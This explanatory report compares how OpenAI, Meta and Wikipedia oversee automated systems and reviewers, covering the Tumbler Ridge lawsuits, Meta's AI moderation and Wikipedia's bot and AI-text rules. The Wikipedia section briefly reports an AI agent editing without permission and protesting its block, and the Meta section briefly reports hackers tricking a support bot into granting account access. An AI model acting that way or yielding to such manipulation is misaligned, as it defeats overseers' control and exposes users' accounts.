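*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company do this for every message it had flagged in the past year. That would be an enormous job if it included every false alarm. Rereading only the cases in which an employee had argued for a referral would take far less work and would still include Van Rootselaar's.

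O'Leary also promised to improve the detection of returning users, periodically reassess the software's thresholds, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Direct contacts could prevent delays when a report would otherwise pass through several agencies. In May, Giansante (2026) complained in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for meeting its commitments.

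### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI answers

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker critically wounded, filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia on March 9. In April, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account. A week later, seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco, as reported in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of negligence and supplying a defective product.

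Thirty more people who were at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on September 21, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

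The most serious allegation about oversight is that OpenAI's investigators wanted to report the account and their superiors stopped them. The September complaints include this allegation, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, went further in an amended complaint on December 8, alleging that the company twice rejected a recommendation to refer the account, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

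| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's reply | Established so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did investigators recommend a report? | Yes, and the company rejected the recommendation twice | Reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning" | OpenAI considered a report and made none until after the shooting |
| Who made the decision? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under Lehane, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved | No court has ruled on this |
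| What was the motive? | Concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation | Neither public image nor valuation played a part | No court has ruled on this |
| Did OpenAI miss the new account? | Yes, and it failed to act on the conversations there | It did not know about the account until after the shooting | The account existed, and OpenAI later gave it to the police |
| How did ChatGPT respond? | It continued to engage with violent planning | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times | A judge has ordered the release of most of the conversations |

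The two sides' accounts of the recommendation may be compatible, because investigators can recommend a report and managers can still conclude that the case falls short of the threshold. The two sides disagree about who those managers were and what they cared about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. As Bond quotes him, Kwon does not say who made the final decision.

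OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September, its lawyers argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In a filing that became public in December, the company also denied having the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. That supports its argument that there was no identifiable victim, but it is a weaker reason for not calling the police, who could have investigated a threat before anyone knew whom it endangered.

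The 1,800 refusals are evidence that ChatGPT often declined to help, but they also raise the question of why so many refusals to one person did not prompt someone to look again. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about newer versions of ChatGPT, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 percent. If she did switch, even perfect monitoring at OpenAI would have missed what she wrote to other tools.

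Until December, outsiders could not compare most of the messages with OpenAI's account of them. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general at the time, said the company had refused to share the chats with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked the court to keep them sealed, citing privacy law and the police investigation, among other reasons.

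On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal and allowed only narrow redactions, such as of instructions for making weapons. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley has not decided whether OpenAI is liable. The hearing on the company's motion to dismiss is set for February 11, 2027.

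### Canada's bill: disclose the threshold, or set one?

Canadian law does not require AI companies to report users who may be planning violence. Giansante contrasts this with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, also wants mandatory reporting.

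These comparisons show that a reporting duty is possible, but not where to set the threshold. A company that is fined for every missed threat but not for mistaken reports has an incentive to report too many people. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations would raise concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights. It wants regulation to address how companies design chatbots.

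Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It said the bill would require chatbot companies to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations" (Government of Canada, 2026). Clause 58 would require them to give a new Digital Safety Commission any criteria they use for alerting the police, according to *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece critical of the bill. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault says the companies would also have to disclose how often they notify the police.

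This is close to what Geist recommended in March, which was to require published standards and annual figures before any lowering of the threshold. It falls short of the clear, enforceable expectations on reporting credible threats that the Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for. As introduced, the clause on police criteria would let a company keep a threshold as high as OpenAI's old one, as long as the company disclosed it.

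Another clause requires the chatbot service to immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person, according to the bill's text on the Parliament of Canada website. This might not have applied in June 2025, because describing violent scenarios is not necessarily expressing an intention to carry them out. A further clause allows regulations to require other measures when users express such an intention. The government could conceivably use it to create a reporting duty, but that clause does not mention one.

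The heritage committee of the House of Commons was still examining the bill in early December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there. Even if the bill passes, many of the duties will stay unclear until the government sets up the commission and consults on regulations, which Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) describes as a "long runway." The maximum fine would be 5 percent of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

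### Which step failed

Detection worked the first time, when software flagged the account eight months before the attack and people read the messages. The clearest failure was in the decision rule, since OpenAI says its revised criteria would have led to a referral to police. If the released chats show a credible and imminent threat, the people who applied the old rule also misjudged the case.

OpenAI failed to recognize Van Rootselaar when she returned, and it failed to revisit her case when it changed the criteria. Doing either could have given its staff another chance to call the police, though nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented the attack.

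The evidence on who had authority to report the user is incomplete, but the employees who wanted a report needed approval from above. That is a sensible safeguard, since a mistaken report can send police to someone's home. But no outside body reviewed decisions not to refer, so their disagreement ended inside the company. According to Giansante, Solomon and Altman discussed after the shooting whether to let Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would expose some private chats to more people, but it would give an employee who disagrees with a manager's decision somewhere else to take the case.

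## Meta: paid reviewers behind automated moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was paying thousands of people to judge posts years before ChatGPT existed. Its software now decides most cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. An outside board can overrule the company, a check OpenAI lacked when it considered the Tumbler Ridge account. Even with published rules and appeals, Meta's reviewers still reach opposite decisions on the same post.

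### From a prediction to a decision

When someone posts on Facebook, an AI model predicts whether the post breaks a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate program can then delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a reviewer. Posts generally go to a reviewer when the model's confidence is too low for automatic action. Meta's description doesn't give the confidence level required.

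The software is good at recognizing copies of posts that Meta has already removed, but it has trouble with slightly altered ones. Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot that adds a computer's menu bar is just as misleading, but another version changes two words and makes the headline true. A person can easily see that the screenshot should be removed and the corrected version should stay, but software struggles to tell them apart.

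Posts that need human review go into a queue. Some depend on context, such as possible bullying between people who know each other, and Meta sends these to reviewers who know the relevant language and subject. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, reviewers can escalate a post to specialists in the company's operations and policy teams.

Software also helps order the review queue. Meta says the main factors are how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or trivial. Now software can close a user's report without a person seeing it. This helps reviewers reach the most dangerous posts sooner, but a cruel post about one teenager, seen only by classmates, will rank low on speed of spread.

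Reports of illegal content in the EU are an exception, because people review all of them except duplicates. Users sent Facebook about 654,000 such notices in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed or restricted the content in 19 percent of cases, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Trusted flaggers, which are officially approved organizations, sent 401, and Meta acted on 79 percent. The 79 percent excludes another 339 of their notices, which Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram and which led to no removals. Even if all of those concerned Facebook, the rate would be 43 percent, more than twice that of ordinary users. Reviewers therefore achieve more in the same time when the people reporting content know the rules.

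### How much people decide

The same report shows how unevenly Meta divides the work between software and people. The table covers removals from Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025, excluding ads and Marketplace listings.

| Type of violation | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
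| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All violations, including others | 23.8 million | 81% |

Software made 81 percent of removals overall, but only 66 percent when spam is excluded. Human reviewers matter most for threats and bullying, where the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. Reviewers made almost nine in ten removals for violence and incitement, or about 3,350 a day.

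These figures count only removals. Reviewers also look at many posts and leave them up, so the table cannot show what share of flagged posts a person sees.

### The Pakistani parliament speech

One video from Pakistan went through almost every stage of this system. On May 16, 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a politician from Balochistan addressing parliament. The arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan a week earlier had set off protests in which at least eight people died. The politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged," as quoted in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and included himself among those who should be sacrificed. Users shared the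 video about 20,000 times.

Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the video 45 times, and ordinary reviewers looked at two of those flags. The first reviewer found no violation, while the second decided that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The later flags probably added little evidence beyond the first flag, because automated systems were judging the same video each time. The reviewers' disagreement was more informative, because it showed that the case was hard.

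The second verdict wasn't final because the news outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta program that gives certain accounts' posts an additional review. The video stayed up while it waited for that review, and Meta's policy and subject specialists then decided that it broke no rule. If someone outside the program had posted the same video, a single reviewer's decision could have been enough to remove it.

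Meta gave two main reasons for leaving the video up. First, its rule allowed even a credible threat if someone shared it for "awareness raising", and Meta considered that a news outlet was doing this when it posted a long extract without endorsing it. Second, Meta considered the speech political exaggeration, not a credible threat. It told the Board that reviewers working at scale can find it difficult to tell the two apart, and that its specialists did so here only after the case was escalated to them.

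The exception may explain why the reviewers disagreed. A reviewer who applied it would leave the video up, while one who considered only the politician's words would remove it.

Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it had created to review its decisions on content. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a case, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board sent Meta 18 written questions and consulted experts on Pakistan's language and culture, who said that the country's politicians often use provocative language to draw attention to an issue. On April 4, 2024, the Board agreed with Meta on both points. It noted that the politician had named no specific targets and had no history of inciting violence.

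Informed people could still disagree. In *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, Maryam Ali Khan (2024) argued on behalf of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, that Meta should have taken the video down.

The Board also criticized the rule. When the outlet posted the video, the awareness-raising exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines, so users could not have known about it. Meta published the exception in December 2023, after the Board recommended this in an earlier case. The public rule still did not explain how to tell a figure of speech from a real threat.

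The ruling came almost 11 months after the post and eight weeks after Pakistan's election. If Meta had wrongly removed the video, the Board would have corrected the mistake too late for voters.

In another case from Pakistan, several reviewers mistakenly cleared a post containing an accusation of blasphemy, which can put the accused in danger there. Users had reported the post repeatedly, and Meta's internal guidance explicitly covered people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan. Specialists saw it only after an automated system called HERO picked it out, apparently once it had gone viral, according to the Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content*. Because the internal guidance was clear this time, the Board asked for better training as well as a clearer public rule.

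### Appeals and error rates

Most disputes never reach the Board. Users can appeal to Meta first, except where there are extreme safety concerns, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company restores posts it removed by mistake. The 2026 edition reports that Meta's enforcement was about 91 percent precise on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, which means that roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

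Earlier in the year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a much smaller figure. Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because this one is a share of everything people posted, while the other is a share of Meta's actions. The number of mistakes could still be large, since 0.1 percent of 200 billion posts would be 200 million.

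Neither figure covers harmful posts that Meta misses. To estimate those, Meta samples content and measures how much of it breaks the rules. The result depends partly on the people who label the samples. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to increase from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work.

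Facebook users in the EU, like ChatGPT users, can take some disputes to an out-of-court body. One is Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that covers Facebook, Instagram and several other platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70 percent of them. This suggests that many users who persist with a complaint have a good case. The figure is not specific to Meta, and it is not an error rate for moderation in general, because people bring the decisions they think are wrong.

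### The reviewers' work

Outside companies employ many of Meta's reviewers. In 2022, Meta said its partners had more than 15,000 reviewers at over 20 sites. One of these partners is the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Facebook (2018) had also reported about 15,000 reviewers, working in over 50 languages. Meta's *Detecting violations* still reports over 15,000 reviewers, but they now cover more than 80 languages. If Meta divided 15,000 reviewers evenly among 80 languages, each language would have fewer than 190 to cover every hour of the day and every kind of violation.

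In the same 2018 statement, Facebook denied a New York Times report that reviewers had quotas. It said that their pay did not depend on how many posts they reviewed and that it encouraged them to take the time they needed. But reviewers can feel pressure to hurry if the queue keeps growing, even without a formal quota. Meta's description of its review teams omits how long a reviewer usually spends on a post and how many reviewers leave each year. Both affect consistency, because a reviewer with only one minute cannot watch all of a ten-minute speech, and new reviewers have seen fewer borderline cases than experienced ones.

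The work can also harm moderators. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) cites a United Nations expert on freedom of expression who warned of the "emotional toll" of the material they have to see.

To build a safety filter for ChatGPT, OpenAI hired Sama, a company whose workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and murder. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. Workers told Time magazine that they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama put the number at around 70. Over an eight-hour shift, that is two to three minutes per passage by the workers' count and almost seven by Sama's. Former employees said they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that the counseling they were offered was not enough.

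Sama also hired Facebook moderators in Kenya, as the technology critic Paris Marx pointed out. A tired moderator may wrongly remove one person's post, while a tired labeler's mistake goes into the training data for a filter that will be applied to everyone. Meta's moderators now do both jobs, because the company trains its software on their decisions.

### More enforcement by AI

Harm to reviewers is one argument for automation, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to AI. Its recent changes began in January 2025, when it promised to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75 percent in US enforcement mistakes.

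On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

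Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that each system will consistently outperform current methods before it makes real decisions. Part of the test is a comparison with Meta's most experienced reviewers. This works well for posts on which experts agree, but for something like the Pakistani speech, Meta first has to decide whose answer counts as correct.

By June, the change was happening faster than "the next few years" had suggested. The Financial Times reported that large language models had already replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta wanted them to handle 90 percent by the end of 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the 90 percent applies only to certain types of content, a limit that Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026)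 omits.

Meta defended the change by citing its own tests, in which the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more violations. Insiders told the Financial Times that the main motive was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI, which Meta denies. Some employees also complained that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta also rejects. One insider said there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

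Thirteen percent fewer errors means the software makes 87 mistakes where people would have made 100. That improvement is modest but worthwhile if the software is also cheaper and spares people from disturbing material. The average does not show which mistakes remain, though. When two reviewers disagree, their disagreement at least reveals a hard case. A single model is likely to make the same mistake on every similar post, and the mistake may go unnoticed until users complain. Automated mistakes can also multiply quickly, as they did in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in Meta's enforcement.

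The models learn from people's past decisions, so they may do worse when slang or politics changes. Vargas Penagos calls this "distribution shift," a drop in performance on material unlike the training data. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct the models. The company has also started using AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misses the same violations as the moderation models, Meta's figures will be too low.

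Critics worry most about countries where Meta already moderates poorly. APC, an international digital-rights network, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) that failures there have turned online abuse into persecution offline. It notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included staff from its integrity teams. But APC also describes the old system as understaffed, inconsistent and slow to answer appeals. The Pakistani cases do not clearly show that people moderate better than software, either. Human specialists judged the speech correctly after software had flagged it 45 times, and software caught the blasphemy post after several people had cleared it.

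As another warning sign, Hutchinson points to a breach in which hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access. The bot handles customer support, not moderation, so the breach is weak evidence of how well AI judges posts. It does show that an AI system Meta trusted to act by itself could fail thousands of times before anyone stopped it.

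### What chatbot review lacks

Meta's oversight is inconsistent even though it follows set procedures. The company has decided in advance who reviews a post, how the post reaches them, which rule applies and where a user can appeal. The two reviewers in the Pakistani case disagreed while working under these procedures, which also gave Meta a way to settle the disagreement.

OpenAI has parts of this, but it lacks fully published criteria and an outside body that gives reasoned rulings on hard cases. Such rulings help even people who never appeal, because anyone can read why the Board accepted the Pakistani video, and the next reviewer who sees a politician's violent metaphor has a precedent to follow. The Board can also press for changes to the rules. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 of its recommendations and had committed to implementing, or at least exploring whether it could implement,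 80 percent of them.

Some of the difference comes from who can see the material. Many people can see a Facebook post, so someone other than its author can report it and challenge a decision to leave it up. Usually only the user sees a ChatGPT conversation, so nobody else can do this. An outside board for chats would have to read private conversations or rely on summaries with identifying details removed.

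Meta's system might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge either. Appeals Centre Europe takes disputes about posts, pages, groups and accounts, but its list does not include a company's decision not to call the police.

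## Wikipedia: volunteer editors who approve, correct and block automated tools

On Wikipedia, volunteers make the decisions about rules and automation that Meta makes for its reviewers. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers and develops the software, but the editors of each language edition write its rules, decide which automated accounts may change articles, and block accounts that misbehave. They have firm control over programs that edit openly, but find it much harder to control text that people copy from a chatbot.

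### How a bot gets permission to edit

A bot is a program that edits Wikipedia by itself or with little human help. Many bots follow simple scripts and use no AI. Wikipedia's bot policy requires every bot to be harmless, useful and approved, to use a separate account, and to have a responsible operator. The separate account has a public history, so anyone can review everything the bot has changed.

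The operator posts a public request that explains what the bot will do and how. Other editors ask questions or object. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with technical experience, can then allow a trial, usually limited to a set number of edits or days. Editors inspect the trial edits, and a member of the group approves the bot, asks for changes or turns it down.

The group approves a bot only for a specific, well-defined task, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018). A bot approved to repair broken links may not start rewriting introductions. This makes the bot easier to oversee, because editors can compare each edit with what the operator promised.

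Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can block a bot that runs without approval, does tasks it wasn't approved for, or malfunctions. Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of a page, so editors can undo the bot's edits.

In 2026, Wikipedia blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and the agent then began publishing posts that complained of discrimination against AI, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). The approval procedure suits such agents poorly because it covers one task at a time, while an agent can do many different things. An agent that uses an ordinary account is also harder to spot than a bot whose operator has announced it. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson,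 *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). He did see a use for agents that alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss.

In May 2007, an editor proposed deleting the Bot Approvals Group's page, calling the group a "rather massive bureaucracy". Other editors kept the page, and the group later tried letting anyone with relevant experience join. It ended the experiment in February 2008, after a member who had joined by self-nomination hastily approved a bot that did not follow the rules, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Open membership had addressed the complaint that the group chose its own members, but it also let less careful people approve bots.

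### ClueBot NG and the price of a false alarm

ClueBot NG has removed vandalism, such as insults and nonsense, from English Wikipedia since 2010. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scores each new edit. If the score is above a threshold, the bot restores the previous version of the page before anyone has looked at the edit.

ClueBot NG's operators train its network on edits that volunteers have labeled as vandalism or not, and test it on other labeled edits. They then choose a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate, the share of good edits the bot would revert by mistake, below a limit they have set. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's own page, the limit in 2024 was 0.1 percent, which let the bot catch about 40 percent of vandalism. With an earlier limit of 0.25 percent, it caught about 55 percent.

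The operators could instead have chosen the threshold with the highest overall accuracy, at which the bot classifies more than 90 percent of edits correctly. But that measure gives the same weight to a missed insult, which a person can still remove later, and a wrongly reverted contribution, which may lead the contributor to give up.

To illustrate the two limits, suppose people make 100,000 edits and 5,000 of them are vandalism. Those two numbers are invented, but the rates are ClueBot NG's.

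| Accepted false-positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 95 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 2,750 | 2,250 | 238 | 92% |

At the stricter limit, the bot makes one mistake for every 21 acts of vandalism it removes. Loosening the limit lets it remove 750 more, but it makes one extra mistake for every five of those.

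Most of these reverts are correct, unlike most flags in the ChatGPT example, because vandalism is far more common in Wikipedia edits than threats are in chats. It is therefore reasonable to let ClueBot NG revert edits without human review, but a chatbot company would be reckless to let software report users to the police that way.

During the discussion of ClueBot NG's second trial, in November 2010, editors posted examples of good edits that the bot had reverted (*Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, 2010). The operator replied that false positives were essentially inevitable and that editors had generally accepted the rate of 0.25 percent. Another editor complained that the bot could make people feel like "prey to a machine" and that appealing its mistakes was arduous. The later limit of 0.1 percent cuts wrongly reverted edits by 60 percent.

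Even when a bot's average error rate is low, its mistakes can harm some editors more than others. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) cites earlier research showing that anti-vandalism bots drive away newcomers by reverting well-meant edits that look suspicious. Someone making a first contribution may not know how to restore an edit and report the error, as an experienced editor would.

### The AI summaries that editors stopped

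In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week test of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles for readers who opted in. The summaries, generated by Cohere's Aya model, were meant to make complex articles easier to understand for people with different reading levels.

Editors were overwhelmingly hostile. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. The Foundation paused the test, a decision that Mezha's *Wikipedia abandons AI article summarization due to editors' protest* (2025) dates to the second day after the announcement.

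Editors could not use the bot approval procedure to veto the feature, because the Foundation was adding it to its own site. Their influence came from their unpaid work, which the Foundation cannot easily replace. The Foundation told 404 Media that the experiment was partly meant to help it work out how the community should moderate such a feature, but it announced the test before securing the editors' support. Reddit's volunteer moderators have had much less say over the AI on their forums.

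The pause is weak evidence of how good the summaries were, because most of the objections came before any full test of how often the model made mistakes or whether readers found the summaries useful.

### The rules on AI-written text

Editors of English Wikipedia rejected a ban on AI-written text in 2023 as too harsh. By August 2025 many had lost patience, and they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete the most obvious cases without the usual seven-day discussion. One reviewer who supported the rule complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts," according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

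The new criterion, G15, covers pages with clear signs that someone published a chatbot's output without checking it, such as references to works that do not exist or leftover phrases like "Up to my last training update". A high score from AI-detection software is not enough, as 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. Like ClueBot NG's strict threshold, this standard protects innocent contributors but misses many real cases, including any chatbot text that someone has tidied up.

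On March 20, 2026, editors went much further by adopting a guideline that prohibits using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had only barred people from generating whole new articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. That is a small group to set a rule for the whole English edition, although the discussion was open to others.

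Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, anyone who saves a raw AI translation as a draft must immediately tag it for review by a person skilled in both languages. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes these restrictions as a "near-blanket ban". The ban and G15 were both still in force in October 2026.

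The ban is hard to enforce because it concerns how someone wrote a text, which other editors usually cannot see. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a chatbot, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. It therefore tells editors not to act on style alone, and to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies and to look at the author's other recent edits. An editor who breaks the ban but carefully checks every sentence may never attract attention.

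### How editors find it

Automatic filters do some of the searching. One has logged edits with possible signs of AI writing since December 2025, and editors added another in September 2026 for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. That same month, Wikipedia began warning people when they paste text that still contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data.

In 2023, volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose guide recommends looking first for suspicious wording or formatting, then checking whether the cited sources support the text. Editors can look through the author's other contributions to see how widespread the problem is. The guide advises them to talk to the author first and to take cases they cannot handle alone to a public noticeboard.

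Checking sources can expose errors that a reader would not suspect. 林 reports that an AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French publications. Neither supported the passage, and the French one was about a different species.

This work is necessary because editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and AI-generated text "really breaks down those signals," longtime editor Sage Ross said, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

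Editors who suspect that a page contains AI-generated text can place a warning banner on it. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026 and studied the reasons editors gave. Before December 2025, only 2 percent of banners came with a reason. From then on, about 65 percent did, which makes the decisions easier to check. But the reasons have been getting shorter, and a growing share only refer to a community page without saying what is wrong with the text.

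The researchers also asked students in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. The students mentioned neutrality and a lack of emotion, whereas Wikipedia's editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group noticed what was unusual for the writing it was used to. Promotional language is a fault in an encyclopedia whoever wrote it, so the banner may be useful even when it wrongly labels text as AI-generated. The researchers did not test how often the editors were right.

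### What the checks have measured

The best figures come from Wiki Education, an organization that brings students and others to Wikipedia and accounts for about 19 percent of new active editors on the English edition. It used Pangram, an AI detector, to check 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 6 percent, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the organization's staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reading the flagged articles.

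Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7 percent of the flagged articles cited fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have passed almost all of the articles.

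The staff reviewed only flagged articles, so the result does not show how much worse AI-written articles are than those students write themselves. The evidence on Pangram's false alarms is stronger. Researchers ran Pangram on student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's launch, without giving it the dates, and it classified all of them as human. It performed poorly on bibliographies and outlines, and Wiki Education turned off alerts for those exercises.

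The organization now checks its participants' edits almost as they make them. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage behind each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may go back in the article. This is a sensible use of an imperfect detector, because a false alarm takes some of an honest student's time but does not lead to punishment.

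Since these checks began, the share of student-added content that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10 percent, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Students may be using chatbots less or disguising the output better. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

Brooks et al. (2024) found that AI-text detectors flagged more than 5 percent of newly created English Wikipedia articles. They had set the detectors to flag 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so roughly a fifth of the flags could be false alarms. Brooks et al. still treat their estimates as lower bounds because detectors also miss AI text.

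Even when an editor confirms that a claim matches its source, a chatbot may have invented the information in that source. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) reports that Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia in France, has joined Next in building a moderation tool against such sites.

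### Unpaid work and thin coverage

A written Wikipedia policy sets out who approves a bot and what it may do, and anyone can read the related discussions. An outsider can look up the accepted error rate of ClueBot NG, but not that of the software that flags chats at OpenAI.

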